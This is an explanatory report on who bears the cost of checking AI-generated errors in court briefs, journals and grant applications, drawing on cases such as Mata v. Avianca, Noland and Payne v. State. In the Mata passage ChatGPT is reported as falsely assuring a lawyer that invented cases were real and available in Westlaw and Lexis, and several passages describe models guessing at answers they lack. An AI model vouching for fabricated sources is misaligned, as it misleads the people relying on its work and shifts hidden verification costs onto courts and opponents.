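# Who checks AI-generated errors when work passes to courts, journals, funders and public bodies

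## Why checking moves from sender to recipient, and what it costs

Courts, scientific journals, research funders and government offices act on documents that other people write, such as briefs, manuscripts and grant applications. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, large language models have written parts of more and more of these documents. These are AI systems that write fluent text on almost any subject and sometimes invent the facts in it. If the person or firm submitting a document (the sender) has not checked it, the job passes to the institution that has to act on it (the recipient), to an opponent or outsider who happens to look, or to nobody. The verification burden is the time and money spent finding out whether submitted work is accurate, and whoever checks the work bears it even when they find no errors.

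The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. In 2023 the claimant's side filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. According to 정 (2026), in *AI가 지어낸 오류, 미검증 책임 따른다*, a Korean column on AI and the law, the lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real. It replied that they were and that they could be found in the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis, but the lawyer never opened either database. Avianca's lawyers searched for the cases, could not find them and told the judge, who imposed a $5,000 fine, payable to the court.

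The party responsible for accuracy, the party that finds the error and the party that bears the cost can all be different, though people tend to conflate them. In *Mata*, the lawyers who filed the brief were responsible for its accuracy, but the other side's lawyers found the errors. The airline, which paid those lawyers, and the court bore the cost of the search.

Responsibility is the easiest to settle because an institution can do it by rule. In March 2026, South Korea's court administration proposed that judges charge costs to parties who file false AI-generated material, restrict their written submissions, record the conduct in the judgment and refer lawyers for discipline. 정 sees the same trend in Korea and abroad, with AI use remaining lawful and liability attaching to the failure to verify. Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* describes cases in China, Germany and the United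 States over whether AI providers are also liable for false material their systems generate.

A rule about responsibility does not find errors, though. Someone needs a reason to look for them and the means to do it. An opposing lawyer has both. A grant application has no opponent, so only the funder's staff and reviewers are in a position to catch a bad reference. Whoever checks bears the burden of checking, even when someone else made the error. If nobody checks, the burden falls later on other people. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, points to the third parties who live with decisions that an overloaded reviewer approved without really reviewing.

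### Why the errors persist, and why they read well

A language model writes by predicting probable words, which does not involve looking up facts. It can therefore produce a case citation with party names, a court, a volume number and a year even if the case does not exist. 정 notes that these errors look like correct answers, so an invented paper may carry the name of a real professor. Careful reading does not help much in catching such errors.

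Developers can train models to decline questions they can't answer reliably, and some do so far more than others. The firm Artificial Analysis tests models' factual recall across law, health, business and other fields, and tracks how often a model guesses when it should have declined. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) gives this "hallucination rate" as 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

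Artificial Analysis' page *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this rate as incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals, so the share of all Astra's responses that are wrong is lower than 59%. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a 59% rate means that about 24 of the other 40 responses are wrong answers and the remaining 16 are partial answers or refusals. The same page lists much lower rates for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (11%) and Gemini 4 Argon (4%).

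The test covers recall of facts. Error rates will be different for a lawyer drafting with a connected legal database, and researchers measure those separately. For a recipient, the spread between models matters more than any one figure, because briefs are not labeled with the model that drafted them. A court cannot tell whether that model guesses 4% or 59% of the time when it lacks the answer.

### Four kinds of error

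The errors themselves differ a good deal in how hard they are to catch.

A fabricated citation refers to a case, paper or other source that does not exist; courts and conferences often call it a hallucinated citation. To catch one, a checker searches for it. This takes minutes and little expertise, and the answer is nearly always yes or no. (Nearly, because databases leave out some unpublished rulings and obscure reports, so a careful checker looks in more than one place.)

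A misquotation attributes words to a real source that does not contain them. To catch one, the checker needs more than the title: they need the full text, which may be behind a paywall, and have to find the relevant passage. After that, comparing the quotation with the passage is still mechanical.

A misrepresented source exists and may be quoted exactly, but it does not support the point the sender cites it for. For example, a judgment may set out a rule and then reject it two pages later. To catch this, the checker has to read a good part of the document and know the field well enough to tell a stretched reading from a false one. Two competent lawyers can disagree about that, so the result of the check is often a matter of opinion.

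A checker cannot find weak reasoning by looking up sources, because every source can be real and fairly described while the conclusion still does not follow. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that checking the reasoning is often the most laborious part of reviewing a scientific paper. A reviewer can get a first impression of a paper's novelty or importance from the abstract and a figure, but to judge whether its claims hold, the reviewer has to trace them through evidence, methods and assumptions, some of which the author never wrote down. In Ma's account, an author starts with something like a web of connected claims and flattens it into prose, so every reader has to rebuild the web. AI-written text may never have had such a web behind it, because the author can get the prose without working out the argument.

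Ma's argument supports only the top of this ranking, and the order of the other three follows from what each check requires. Fabricated citations are the easiest errors to prove, so their prominence in public scandals is weak evidence that they are the most common.

### What checking costs

Suppose a recipient gets *n* submissions with *c* checkable claims in each, and one claim takes *t* minutes to check. Checking everything takes

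*n* × *c* × *t* minutes.

The error rate appears nowhere in this. A reader who does not know which claims are bad has to check the good ones too.

The error rate matters for what the checking yields. Let *p* be the share of claims that are wrong, and *d* the probability that a check on a wrong claim detects the error. The recipient then finds *n* × *c* × *p* × *d* errors. Divide the total time by that number and most of the terms cancel, which leaves a cost per error found of

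*t* ÷ (*p* × *d*).

If each citation takes five minutes to check, a brief with 40 citations takes 200 minutes. Assuming a check never misses (*d* = 1), the checker finds two bad citations per brief when 5% are bad, or one for every 100 minutes of checking. When 1% are bad, the checker finds two in every five briefs, or one for every 500 minutes.

A more accurate model makes checking seem less worthwhile. Checking still takes 200 minutes but finds only a fifth as many errors, and a law clerk who has found nothing wrong in several briefs has an understandable reason to stop. Yet an error that gets into a judgment does as much damage as before.

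The share of bad references in real work can be much higher than 5%. When Deloitte Australia had to correct a government report in 2025, it reportedly deleted 14 of the 141 references. Checking all 141 at five minutes each would have taken just under 12 hours, or about 50 minutes for each deleted reference.

Five minutes is reasonable for checking whether a case exists, but far too short for checking whether it supports the argument. At an assumed 30 minutes per citation, the same 40-citation brief takes 20 hours. Subtler errors are also harder to detect. If *d* falls to one half, the checking time per error found doubles and the check misses half the errors.

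Total checking time also grows with the number of people checking. If opposing counsel and a judge's clerk each go through the brief, the 200 minutes become 400; three reviewers who each check a paper of the same size spend 600. Ma argues more generally that an author puts an argument in order once, but every verifier has to take it apart again. Repeated checks catch more errors, but each finds far fewer new ones than the last. Suppose each checker independently catches 80% of bad citations, and 5% of citations are bad. The first checker spends 125 minutes per error found. The second spends 625 minutes per new error, because the first has already caught most of them.

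An institution can keep up only if the work of checking each submission, multiplied by the number of submissions, stays within what its staff and volunteers can do. Ma sets out this condition for scientific fields, and it also applies to courts, where submissions are rising partly because people without lawyers now draft with AI.

Checking a random sample takes less time but finds proportionately fewer errors, so the time spent per error found stays the same. A clerk who checks four randomly chosen citations out of 40 spends 20 minutes and misses about nine errors in ten. The time per error falls only if something shows the checker where to look. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI tools in regulated firms, reports that a reviewer had to read all of a tool's output when it gave no signal of its confidence, because nothing distinguished the safe parts from the rest. When the tool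 had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, and errors stayed within the set tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool verify its own output reduced the share to 44%, but took 2.3 times as long and was the only arrangement that exceeded the error limit.

Those savings go to whoever uses the tool. A court that receives a brief usually doesn't see any confidence scores the tool showed the sender.

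### Why the sender is usually the cheapest checker

In the economics of law, the "cheapest cost avoider" is the party who can prevent a harm at least expense. The idea comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), a book on the law of compensation for injuries. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) turned it into a test for judges. Under this test, the court places the loss on the party that was "in the best position to make the cost-benefit analysis" between the cost of accidents and the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result.

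The usual test of negligence requires more from the court. In the American judge Learned Hand's 1947 version, a defendant is at fault if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident times the loss, so the court has to estimate all three. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, stress that Calabresi's test saves the court much of this work, because it need not decide whether anyone should have prevented the injury, only who was better placed to make that decision. They describe a Venice court that in 2003 held the education authorities liable for a pupil who fell against a glass wall in a school gym. The school could have fitted unbreakable glass, while the pupil could have done little to avoid the accident except skip the class.

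The sender is normally better placed to check submitted work. The sender knows which passages came from a model and ought to have had the sources open while writing. A sender who doubts a citation can delete it, whereas a recipient has to investigate. The sender also checks once, before the copies go out, which cuts the 400 or 600 minutes of downstream checking to 200 if recipients can rely on the result. Only the sender controls how many claims the document makes.

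Senders cannot always check their own work. 정 observes that only someone who knows a field can verify work in it, and many senders lack that knowledge. A person suing without a lawyer may be able to confirm that a case exists but be unable to tell what it decided, which a law clerk could see in a few minutes. *Verified, not generated* (2026) similarly argues that the burden on students who learn from unchecked AI material is regressive, because it falls most heavily on those least able to bear it.

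The larger difficulty is that the person who can check most cheaply may have little reason to do so. If the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, checking the 40-citation brief costs $1,000. If the only penalty is a $5,000 fine, skipping the check saves money on average whenever the chance of a fine is below 20%. Professional discipline and a damaged reputation add reasons to check, but the sender still pays for the whole check while other people get much of the benefit. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives a general model of this problem. A rational worker chooses how much to delegate to AI and how much effort to put into verifying it, while the institution judges the results by its own standards. Some workers then delegate too much and check too little, even though AI has improved their basic success rate. Very small differences in verification skill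 can determine whether a worker does this. The result is theoretical, and it doesn't depend on workers being lazy or biased.

Some senders also believe their work has already been checked. *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, a commentary by Brinsa, describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who believed that a legal AI platform was connected to Westlaw and checked citations itself. The platform did not check them, and nonexistent authorities appeared across eight filings.

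There is some evidence of the shift inside companies. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,534 knowledge workers at Microsoft and asked what counts as good and bad practice when a colleague sends them AI-assisted work. Of those who answered, 63.6% wanted the colleague to have read and verified it first, and 18.9% said that skipping checking or editing passes that work to the reader. The paper also cites a survey of US desk workers in which 38% said they had received low-quality AI output, or "workslop", and estimated that they lost 3.4 hours a month to it. These complaints are about people the respondents will keep working with, whereas a journal or a funder may never hear from the sender again.

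### Polish as a sign of care

Recipients used to have a quick substitute for checking. Clean prose, correct formatting and a long reference list took hours to produce, and someone who had put in those hours had probably read the sources. Ma describes authorship itself as a costly signal of seriousness. In the cost model, the effort of writing limited *n*, the number of submissions, and a document's polish gave readers a rough idea of *p*, its likely error rate, so they could focus on the less polished ones.

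Language models have weakened both effects. *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) gives the example of *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that temporarily closed to new submissions in 2023 after a flood of machine-written stories. People had apparently produced many of them by pasting the magazine's guidelines into a chatbot. Polish can now mislead, because it still suggests care to readers who learned to trust it. One of the Microsoft employees whom Choudhuri and colleagues quote complained of drafts in which "the confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics".

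This also burdens honest senders. There is no reliable way to tell human from machine text after the fact, so *Flow-by-Flow* argues that reviewers have to assume any submission may be AI-generated, which makes review more work even when someone wrote the submission unaided.

It is fair to object that none of this is new, since institutions have always received bad work and, as Ma grants, peer review developed to filter it. Judging work by its polish was also never very reliable, because careless people could pay for an editor while careful people who wrote awkwardly or in a second language were held back. Schneier and Sanders object to using AI for fraud, but they welcome its help with writing because it gives a scientist without funds or a citizen writing to a legislator the kind of help that richer researchers, job applicants and lobbyists have long bought from people.

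This seems right about who gains, and it is a good argument against banning AI-assisted submissions. But an honest applicant's AI-polished proposal still takes as long to verify as a careless one, and the reviewer cannot tell beforehand which is which. Better models will lower the error rate, but by the arithmetic above, a full check will take just as long unless software also cuts the minutes per claim. Meanwhile, overloaded reviewers look for shortcuts. *Flow-by-Flow* lists the likely ones as the sender's affiliation, reputation and representation, which first-time applicants and people without lawyers lack.

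## Fabricated citations in US court filings: who finds them and who pays

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that they have made "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the legal claims. Carelessness is enough to break the rule, and signers are responsible even if they relied on a colleague or a program. A judge who suspects a breach orders the lawyer to explain it (an "order to show cause") and can then impose a penalty (a "sanction") such as a fine, a fee award or a struck brief. State courts and federal appeals courts have similar rules.

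Judge Kearney (2026), in *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc*, traced how errors got into a brief in a Pennsylvania trademark case and who found them. A newly hired law graduate at a New York firm did the research with Lexis+ AI and Protégé, two AI tools sold to lawyers. The senior lawyer asked her to double-check the citations, took her word that she had, and signed the brief. He or she did not belong to the Pennsylvania court's bar, so a local lawyer also signed the brief and filed it without having read the cases. The opposing lawyers spotted one quotation that was not in the decision cited for it. The judge's staff found eight defective citations, including real cases cited for things they did not decide. The staff had begun drafting an order to show cause before the opponents replied, but waited to see whether the reply would also contain false citations, which it did not.

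Both signers had a duty to read the cases. Checking by others has traditionally been selective. A court's filing office checks form and deadlines, not whether the cited cases exist. Opposing lawyers read the cases that matter to the argument. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, says in ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* that lawyers may have double-checked an opponent's other citations only if something "seemed off or questionable". A judge's law clerks, who are usually recent graduates, look up the authorities the decision depends on. A citation for a point nobody disputes can therefore reach judgment without anyone opening the case.

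### What the best count includes

When the court asked the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* about the six invented cases they had cited, they stood by them and filed what they said were copies of the decisions. ChatGPT had written these too, and one listed a real federal judge, Patrick Higginbotham, as a member of the panel. The court fined the lawyers $5,000, partly because it found that they had acted in bad faith after the other side raised the problem.

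*Mata* is one of the earliest entries in the database that most judges and journalists now use to measure the problem. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started the database in April 2025. It had 712 cases worldwide in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). On 10 October 2026 it had 2,184. The total was 2,334 by 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

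Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts only decisions in which a court addressed the problem. It includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. It leaves out mere allegations, and Charlotin says the full number of fake citations is necessarily larger. The count misses fakes that nobody looked up, and fakes that the filer withdrew after an opponent pointed them out but before the judge mentioned them.

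Some entries record only a warning, not a sanction. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October and counted 1,492 US entries. Self-represented litigants, who bring or defend a case without a lawyer, accounted for 885. Another 587 involved lawyers, rising from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Charlotin's count of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He mostly credits better AI models and tools, and he told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. The fall is probably real, although the last figure covers only part of a quarter and some recent decisions will turn up late. It also reflects filings from several months earlier more than current ones. In one federal appeal, the court issued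 its first order about a brief three months after it was filed and imposed the sanction two months later.

Better models are a plausible cause, but the research on them is out of date. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently. The newest model the paper mentions is GPT-5.1, which is too old to be much evidence about what lawyers used in late 2026.

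The types of errors may also be changing. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) wrote in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* in February that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. If these harder-to-find errors are replacing invented cases, the number of decisions could fall without an equal fall in bad citations.

### Who finds the errors

No study seems to have measured how often opponents find these errors and how often courts do. Charlotin's database has columns for the type of party, the AI tool, the errors and the penalty, but none for who found the errors. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society analyzed 114 US cases involving lawyers, taken from the database in October 2025. It included errors identified by the opponent, the court or both, but did not distinguish between them. Bloomberg Government reports that opposing lawyers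 often point out fabricated citations and that judges sometimes discover them.

In *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, the litigator Tamara Barago (2026) collects cases in which opponents caught the errors. In a New York bankruptcy, the firm Boies Schiller Flexner told Sullivan & Cromwell about errors in an emergency motion. Sullivan & Cromwell then reviewed its filings, listed the errors in a letter to the court and promised a corrected version. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a lawyer for one defendant wrote privately to another defendant's lawyer about false citations, and went to the judge only after that lawyer did nothing.

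In *Fletcher*, the court found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact in a reply brief. A reply brief is normally the last brief in an appeal, and the other side has no automatic right to answer it. In a New York case, a magistrate judge found that five cases cited in one motion did not exist. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, in which the court discovered many erroneous citations in the petitioner's brief.

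A tally of published decisions would probably understate the share of fabricated citations that opponents find, because private corrections often leave no decision behind. It would also misrepresent who makes the mistakes. Stanford CIS found that 90% of the law firms in its sample were solo or small practices. Lawyers at these firms may well have poorer access to research databases (those in *Mata* blamed a limited subscription), but a large firm facing another large firm may also be better able to fix an error before a judge has to rule on it. Working out how much more likely small firms are to file fabricated citations would also require knowing how many filings come from them overall.

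Opponents are a useful check only if they are more careful than the filer. In June 2026, Amir reported that a judge had removed the lawyers from a case after discovering that both had used AI to argue it (*Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*). This makes Kearney's decision to wait for the other side's brief look sensible.

### *Noland*: an appeal in which neither side noticed

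*Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), a California Court of Appeal decision, gives the clearest account of what happens when the opponent misses every fabricated citation. Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent, sued the owners of two Los Angeles properties over unpaid wages and commissions. She lost without a trial and appealed. The court called it a straightforward appeal that would not normally deserve publication.

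Noland's lawyer filed an opening brief containing 23 quotations from earlier cases, 21 of them fabricated. The reply brief contained many more fabrications. Most of the cases were real, so searching for their names would have turned up few of the errors. The opening brief quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* on the purpose of a rule about summary judgment, the procedure by which Noland had lost, but *Schimmel* does not mention summary judgment. Another quotation, attributed to *Heckert v. MacDonald*, referred to "frivolous litigation tactics", but neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears in that decision. The judges found the fabrications by opening the cases and looking for the quoted words. The lawyers for the property owners had answered Noland's arguments on the merits, and apparently learned of the fabrications only when the court ordered her lawyer to explain them.

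The lawyer admitted relying on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and said he had not known that AI could invent legal authority. The court accepted that he had not meant to deceive, but noted that the State Bar had published guidance on the risk almost two years earlier. He also argued that the underlying law was sound even if the citations were not. The judges replied that it was his job to find authority for his client's case. They had also researched the issues themselves and found the client's arguments meritless.

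The judges fined the lawyer $10,000, payable to the court, and called the amount conservative. More than a decade earlier, California appeals courts had imposed $6,000 to $12,500 for frivolous appeals, generally based on what such an appeal cost the court to process. The judges also sent their opinion to the State Bar and ordered the lawyer to give a copy to his client, Noland. They could have dismissed the appeal but did not, because there was no sign that Noland knew what her lawyer had done, and the owners had already responded to her arguments.

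The owners asked for all their legal fees for the appeal and got none, though they recovered the routine costs that go to the winner. The court refused the fees because their lawyers had not alerted it to the fabricated citations and had not submitted a statement of their fees. Most of the commentary is about the failure to alert the court. WisBlawg (2025), a law library's blog, called this part of the ruling an unexpected twist that could put fee awards at risk for lawyers who miss an opponent's fakes. The missing statement also matters, because it leaves open what the court would have done with a properly documented request. The court was deciding whether the owners' lawyers should be paid, although UIC Law Library describes the judges as declining to sanction those lawyers.

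### A developing duty to check the other side

Other judges have since expected more of opposing lawyers than the court did in *Noland*. In November 2025, after a hearing, Minnesota judge Laurie Miller found nonexistent cases in a brief by looking up its main authorities. The opposing lawyer admitted that he had not looked at the cases his opponent cited. Miller did not punish him, but wrote that courts should not be "the last line of defense" and that lawyers on both sides must do a basic check of each other's citations. A month later, in *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, a Mississippi federal judge noted that the defendant could have reported a fictitious citation, and told all parties to be diligent about reporting them in future. The judge was following a Texas decision, *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, which warned that undetected errors could lead to an outcome that the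 law does not support.

The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, expressed the same expectation in *Dec v. Mullin*, an immigration appeal decided in March 2026. Danuta Dec's lawyer had cited two cases and one quotation that did not exist. The lawyer denied using AI and thought she had copied the passage from an old brief. The court publicly admonished her and said the government lawyers' failure to catch the errors also gave it pause, "albeit to a lesser degree". The National Law Review notes that this comment did not create a formal duty to check an opponent's brief.

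Eugene Volokh, a law professor who has followed these decisions, at first thought lawyers should have no duty to check the other side's citations. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side*, he writes that a lawyer will want to read any case critical to the opponent's argument, but that many citations support side points nobody contests. The client pays for the time it takes to run a brief through a commercial checking tool, make sure each flag is more than a typing error and write up the result. Volokh now advises lawyers to check anyway, because judges get annoyed with those who don't.

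*Dec* is a good test of the objection because the false citations there mainly supported the standard of review, on which the two sides agreed, so checking them would not have helped the government's case. April Dawson, a law school dean quoted by ABA Journal, argues that reading the cases an opponent relies on is part of representing a client well. That is persuasive for the cases the argument depends on, but checking the others benefits the court and later litigants, who need the body of precedent to be reliable. There may be good reasons to require these checks, since a lawyer who is already reading the brief can do them more cheaply than a judge starting from nothing, but Volokh is right that the client pays for what is a public service.

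As a rough estimate, checking a brief with 40 citations for fabricated cases takes 200 minutes at five minutes each, and costs $1,000 if the lawyer charges $300 an hour. If one brief in 50 contains a fabricated case, opponents who check every brief spend $50,000 for each bad one they find. A fee award can repay the client in that one case, but the other 49 clients have paid for checks that found nothing. Software that verifies citations in bulk would reduce the cost, as both Miller and the Seventh Circuit pointed out, though someone still has to review what it flags.

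For now the consequences of not checking are mild. Judges have expressed disappointment, and a few have refused fees. Wilkinson calls it a "slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own submissions are accurate. A California litigant in a dog custody dispute did lose an argument on appeal in March 2026, but his lawyer had both missed two fake cases and included them in a draft order that the trial judge adopted.

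### Who gets the money

Who finds an error can affect who gets paid for it. Under Rule 11, a judge can order a filer to pay the opponent's legal fees only if the opponent has formally asked for sanctions. When the judge acts alone, a fine normally goes to the court. The opponent must first send the request to the filer and wait 21 days. If the filer withdraws or corrects the document in that time, the filer avoids sanctions under the opponent's request, and the opponent may have to bear the cost of finding the error. Judges sometimes award fees under other powers, but they expect early notice and good records.

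The opponents in *Williams v. Honl*, an Oregon appeal, identified the errors, submitted a detailed billing statement and recovered just over $8,000. In Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations. The matter involving the law firm Gordon Rees cost about $55,000 in opponents' fees. The largest sum connected with a US lawyer in Vaquill AI's count is $110,204, in an Oregon federal case. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a lawyer who had to pay opponents' costs, capped at $10,000, over three filings in a Massachusetts insurance case. In a New York case that Barago recounts, one defendant got nothing because its reply had not mentioned the fake cases and it had no evidence of hours spent on them.

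| Case | Who found the errors | Payment ordered | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* (2023) | Opponents | $5,000 | The court |
| *Noland* (2025) | The court | $10,000 | The court |
| Illinois case (2025) | Opponents | $59,500 | Opposing law firm |
| *Lifetime Well* (2026) | Judge's staff (eight), opponents (one) | $4,000 | A legal charity |
| *Fletcher* (2026) | The court | $2,500 | The court |
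| *Dec* (2026) | The court | None | Nobody |
| *Williams* (2026) | Opponents | Just over $8,000 | Opponents |

The opponents in *Lifetime Well* had told Judge Kearney what they spent on the flawed motion. Kearney considered the financial harm fairly small and sent the senior lawyer's $4,000 to a legal aid project for small businesses.

Much of the expense comes after the first discovery, because corrections need checking too. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which the plaintiff's lawyers found six nonexistent cases in the opening brief. In reply, the defendant admitted "a serious error" but cited more fictitious cases, and the appeal papers eventually contained 23 fake citations. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a Delaware lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd* responded after the defendants reported fabricated quotations. He filed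 a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks but kept the same false descriptions of the cases, so the defendants had to write to the court again.

Judges also complain about the work that false citations create. The Seventh Circuit said that tracing the citations, questioning the lawyer and judging how serious the violation was amounted to "a case within a case". In *Fletcher*, the lawyer said her errors came from inaccurate summaries on public legal websites, so the court checked the summaries of her cited cases on three such sites and found none of the false quotations. Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo, whose Texas court has one of the busiest dockets in the country, wrote that the court had "scant resources to spare" for finding false citations, let alone for studying the growing case law about them.

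Nobody knows how many hours judges and their clerks spend on this. A law firm that wants its fees back has to produce a billing statement, so its costs are on record. Judges and clerks do not bill, and none of the orders above gives a figure for their time. The closest figure is the California range of $6,000 to $12,500, but that is for processing an entire frivolous appeal. Even when the court receives the fine, it does not recover the staff time, and other litigants wait longer for their cases to be heard.

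### Do sanctions and certificates move the work back?

Fines alone give a lawyer little reason to check. In Vaquill AI's count, only 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers had a dollar figure above $1. Those amounts include fee awards, and their median was $3,000. If checking a brief costs $1,000, a $3,000 penalty makes the check worth the money only if the chance of being penalized is above one in three. The actual chance is surely much lower, because the brief must contain an error, someone has to notice it and the judge has to order payment.

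The other penalties are more frightening. Of the 587 entries, 116 record a professional sanction. In June 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months. The *Flycatcher* judge entered a default judgment, so the client lost the case. These outcomes give a lawyer good reason to spend three hours checking.

But severe penalties often depend on what the lawyer does after getting caught. The *Fletcher* court said it would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if the lawyer had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. Dec's lawyer apologized and received only an admonishment. Leniency makes sense for the court because a prompt confession saves it an investigation, but leniency also reduces the penalty lawyers can expect for not checking their citations.

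Penalties also vary a good deal from judge to judge. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* recounts an appeal in which the majority merely told a creditor's lawyer to take more care. Judge Hamilton, dissenting, wanted sanctions because the errors had made the court's work harder. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) calls sanctions reactive and unevenly applied, and cites an Indiana decision in which the court concluded that earlier, lighter penalties had not deterred lawyers. Since then the quarterly counts have fallen. Tougher penalties and better models may both have contributed, but nobody has separated their effects.

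Sanctions have changed how some sanctioned lawyers work. The local lawyer in *Lifetime Well* now has an agreement with the New York firm to receive its drafts and copies of all supporting authorities at least 48 hours before the deadline, and he certifies his review when he files. He can therefore check the drafts against their sources before filing, when checking costs least.

In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered requiring lawyers and self-represented litigants to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked its output. Many of the thirteen public comments objected that existing rules already required accuracy, and the court dropped the proposal, concluding that those rules were enough of a deterrent. In February 2026 the same court wrote in *Fletcher* that the problem was getting worse. The court seems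 to have been wrong about the existing rules, but that doesn't mean the certificate would have worked. The lawyer in *Fletcher* gave three judges evasive answers about her use of AI, and she might well have signed a false certificate.

*Commit or Abstain?* reports two proposals for more specific wording. Texas has proposed that signers vouch for their citations, quotations and descriptions of what cases decided, and California's State Bar has proposed an explicit duty to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate.

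Such rules have some advantages over a general duty. A specific statement reminds filers of the duty when they file, and it may reach people without lawyers who have never heard of Rule 11. It is also easier to punish a lawyer for a false certificate than to argue about what inquiry was reasonable. But a court still has to look up the citations to know whether a certificate is true. Both lawyers in *Lifetime Well* had certified their brief under Rule 11 by signing it, though neither had read the cases.

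A fair test of such a rule would compare filings before and after it took effect with filings in similar states, and would include briefs that no judge has complained about. Charlotin's worldwide count could not show whether such a rule works, because it was already falling while the Texas and California rules were still proposals.

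## Court orders and arbitral awards that relied on fabricated authorities

In most cases so far, someone found the false citations before a court relied on them. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a California insurance dispute, Michael Wilner came close, by his own account, to putting invented cases in an order. Wilner, a retired judge serving as a special master (a court appointee who handles part of a case), read a brief from the plaintiff's lawyers and was "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by its authorities. He looked them up to learn more and found that at least two did not exist. A busier judge might have accepted the argument without checking. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and Wilner ordered the plaintiff's two law firms to pay roughly $31,000 towards the insurer's costs.

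### How a party's draft becomes a ruling

A judge who has decided a dispute often asks one side's lawyer to draft the order. The judge then signs this draft, called a proposed order, with or without changes. The Volokh Conspiracy describes this practice as common in many US state courts. It saves the judge time, and for a routine ruling the lawyer mostly writes down what the judge said at the hearing.

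A judge reading such a draft will naturally check whether it matches the ruling. A draft can pass that check even if it cites invented cases, especially if they look familiar because the same lawyer cited them in earlier briefs.

The judge's signature makes the text binding on the parties. It also makes the errors harder to challenge, because appeal courts start by presuming that the trial court followed the law. Other lawyers may assume from the signature that someone has checked the citations. James Mixon, a managing attorney at a California appeal court, calls this process "citation laundering" (Mixon (2026), in *Citation Laundering*).

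### *Payne v. State*

Hannah Payne, who was sentenced to life in prison plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, asked the trial court in Clayton County, Georgia, for a new trial. Deborah Leslie, the assistant district attorney opposing her, used AI software to draft the state's briefs and did not check the cases it supplied. The trial judge denied Payne's request on 12 September 2025 in an order that Leslie had mostly drafted. Payne appealed to the Georgia Supreme Court, where Leslie's brief misrepresented more cases.

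The Georgia Supreme Court justices raised the false citations at oral argument in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* in March 2026. Their opinion leaves open whether Payne's lawyers had noticed the false citations. Leslie told the justices that she did not believe the citations had been in her draft, which had been "revised". The justices replied that the same cases appeared in her trial briefs, and ordered her to explain nine of them in writing.

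A week later Leslie admitted using AI for both the briefs and the proposed order. She identified 12 more bad citations in her trial briefs and withdrew nine authorities from her appeal brief. The state's highest court had ordered this review, and its justices found at least one bad citation she had missed. At least 11 of the bad citations were in the trial judge's order.

In May 2026 the court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months, required 12 extra hours of legal training and admonished her and the district attorney's office. Two justices dissented from admonishing the office because the district attorney had already apologized and disciplined Leslie. The suspension does not cover trial courts, where she had filed most of the false citations.

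The court also vacated (cancelled) the order denying a new trial and told the trial court to write another, this time without a draft from either side's lawyers. The justices wrote that the misconduct had "sidetracked" them from deciding Payne's appeal and had taken significant time and resources. Payne had no part in the error, but she remains in prison with her conviction in place while her appeal waits.

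### Two family cases with opposite results

Georgia's Court of Appeals had dealt with a similar order ten months earlier. Sufyan Esaam divorced Nimat Shahid in 2022 after serving her only by a published notice. Shahid, who had moved to Texas, argued that he had not tried hard enough to find her. The trial court refused to reopen the case. Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had apparently drafted the court's order, which cited two cases that do not exist.

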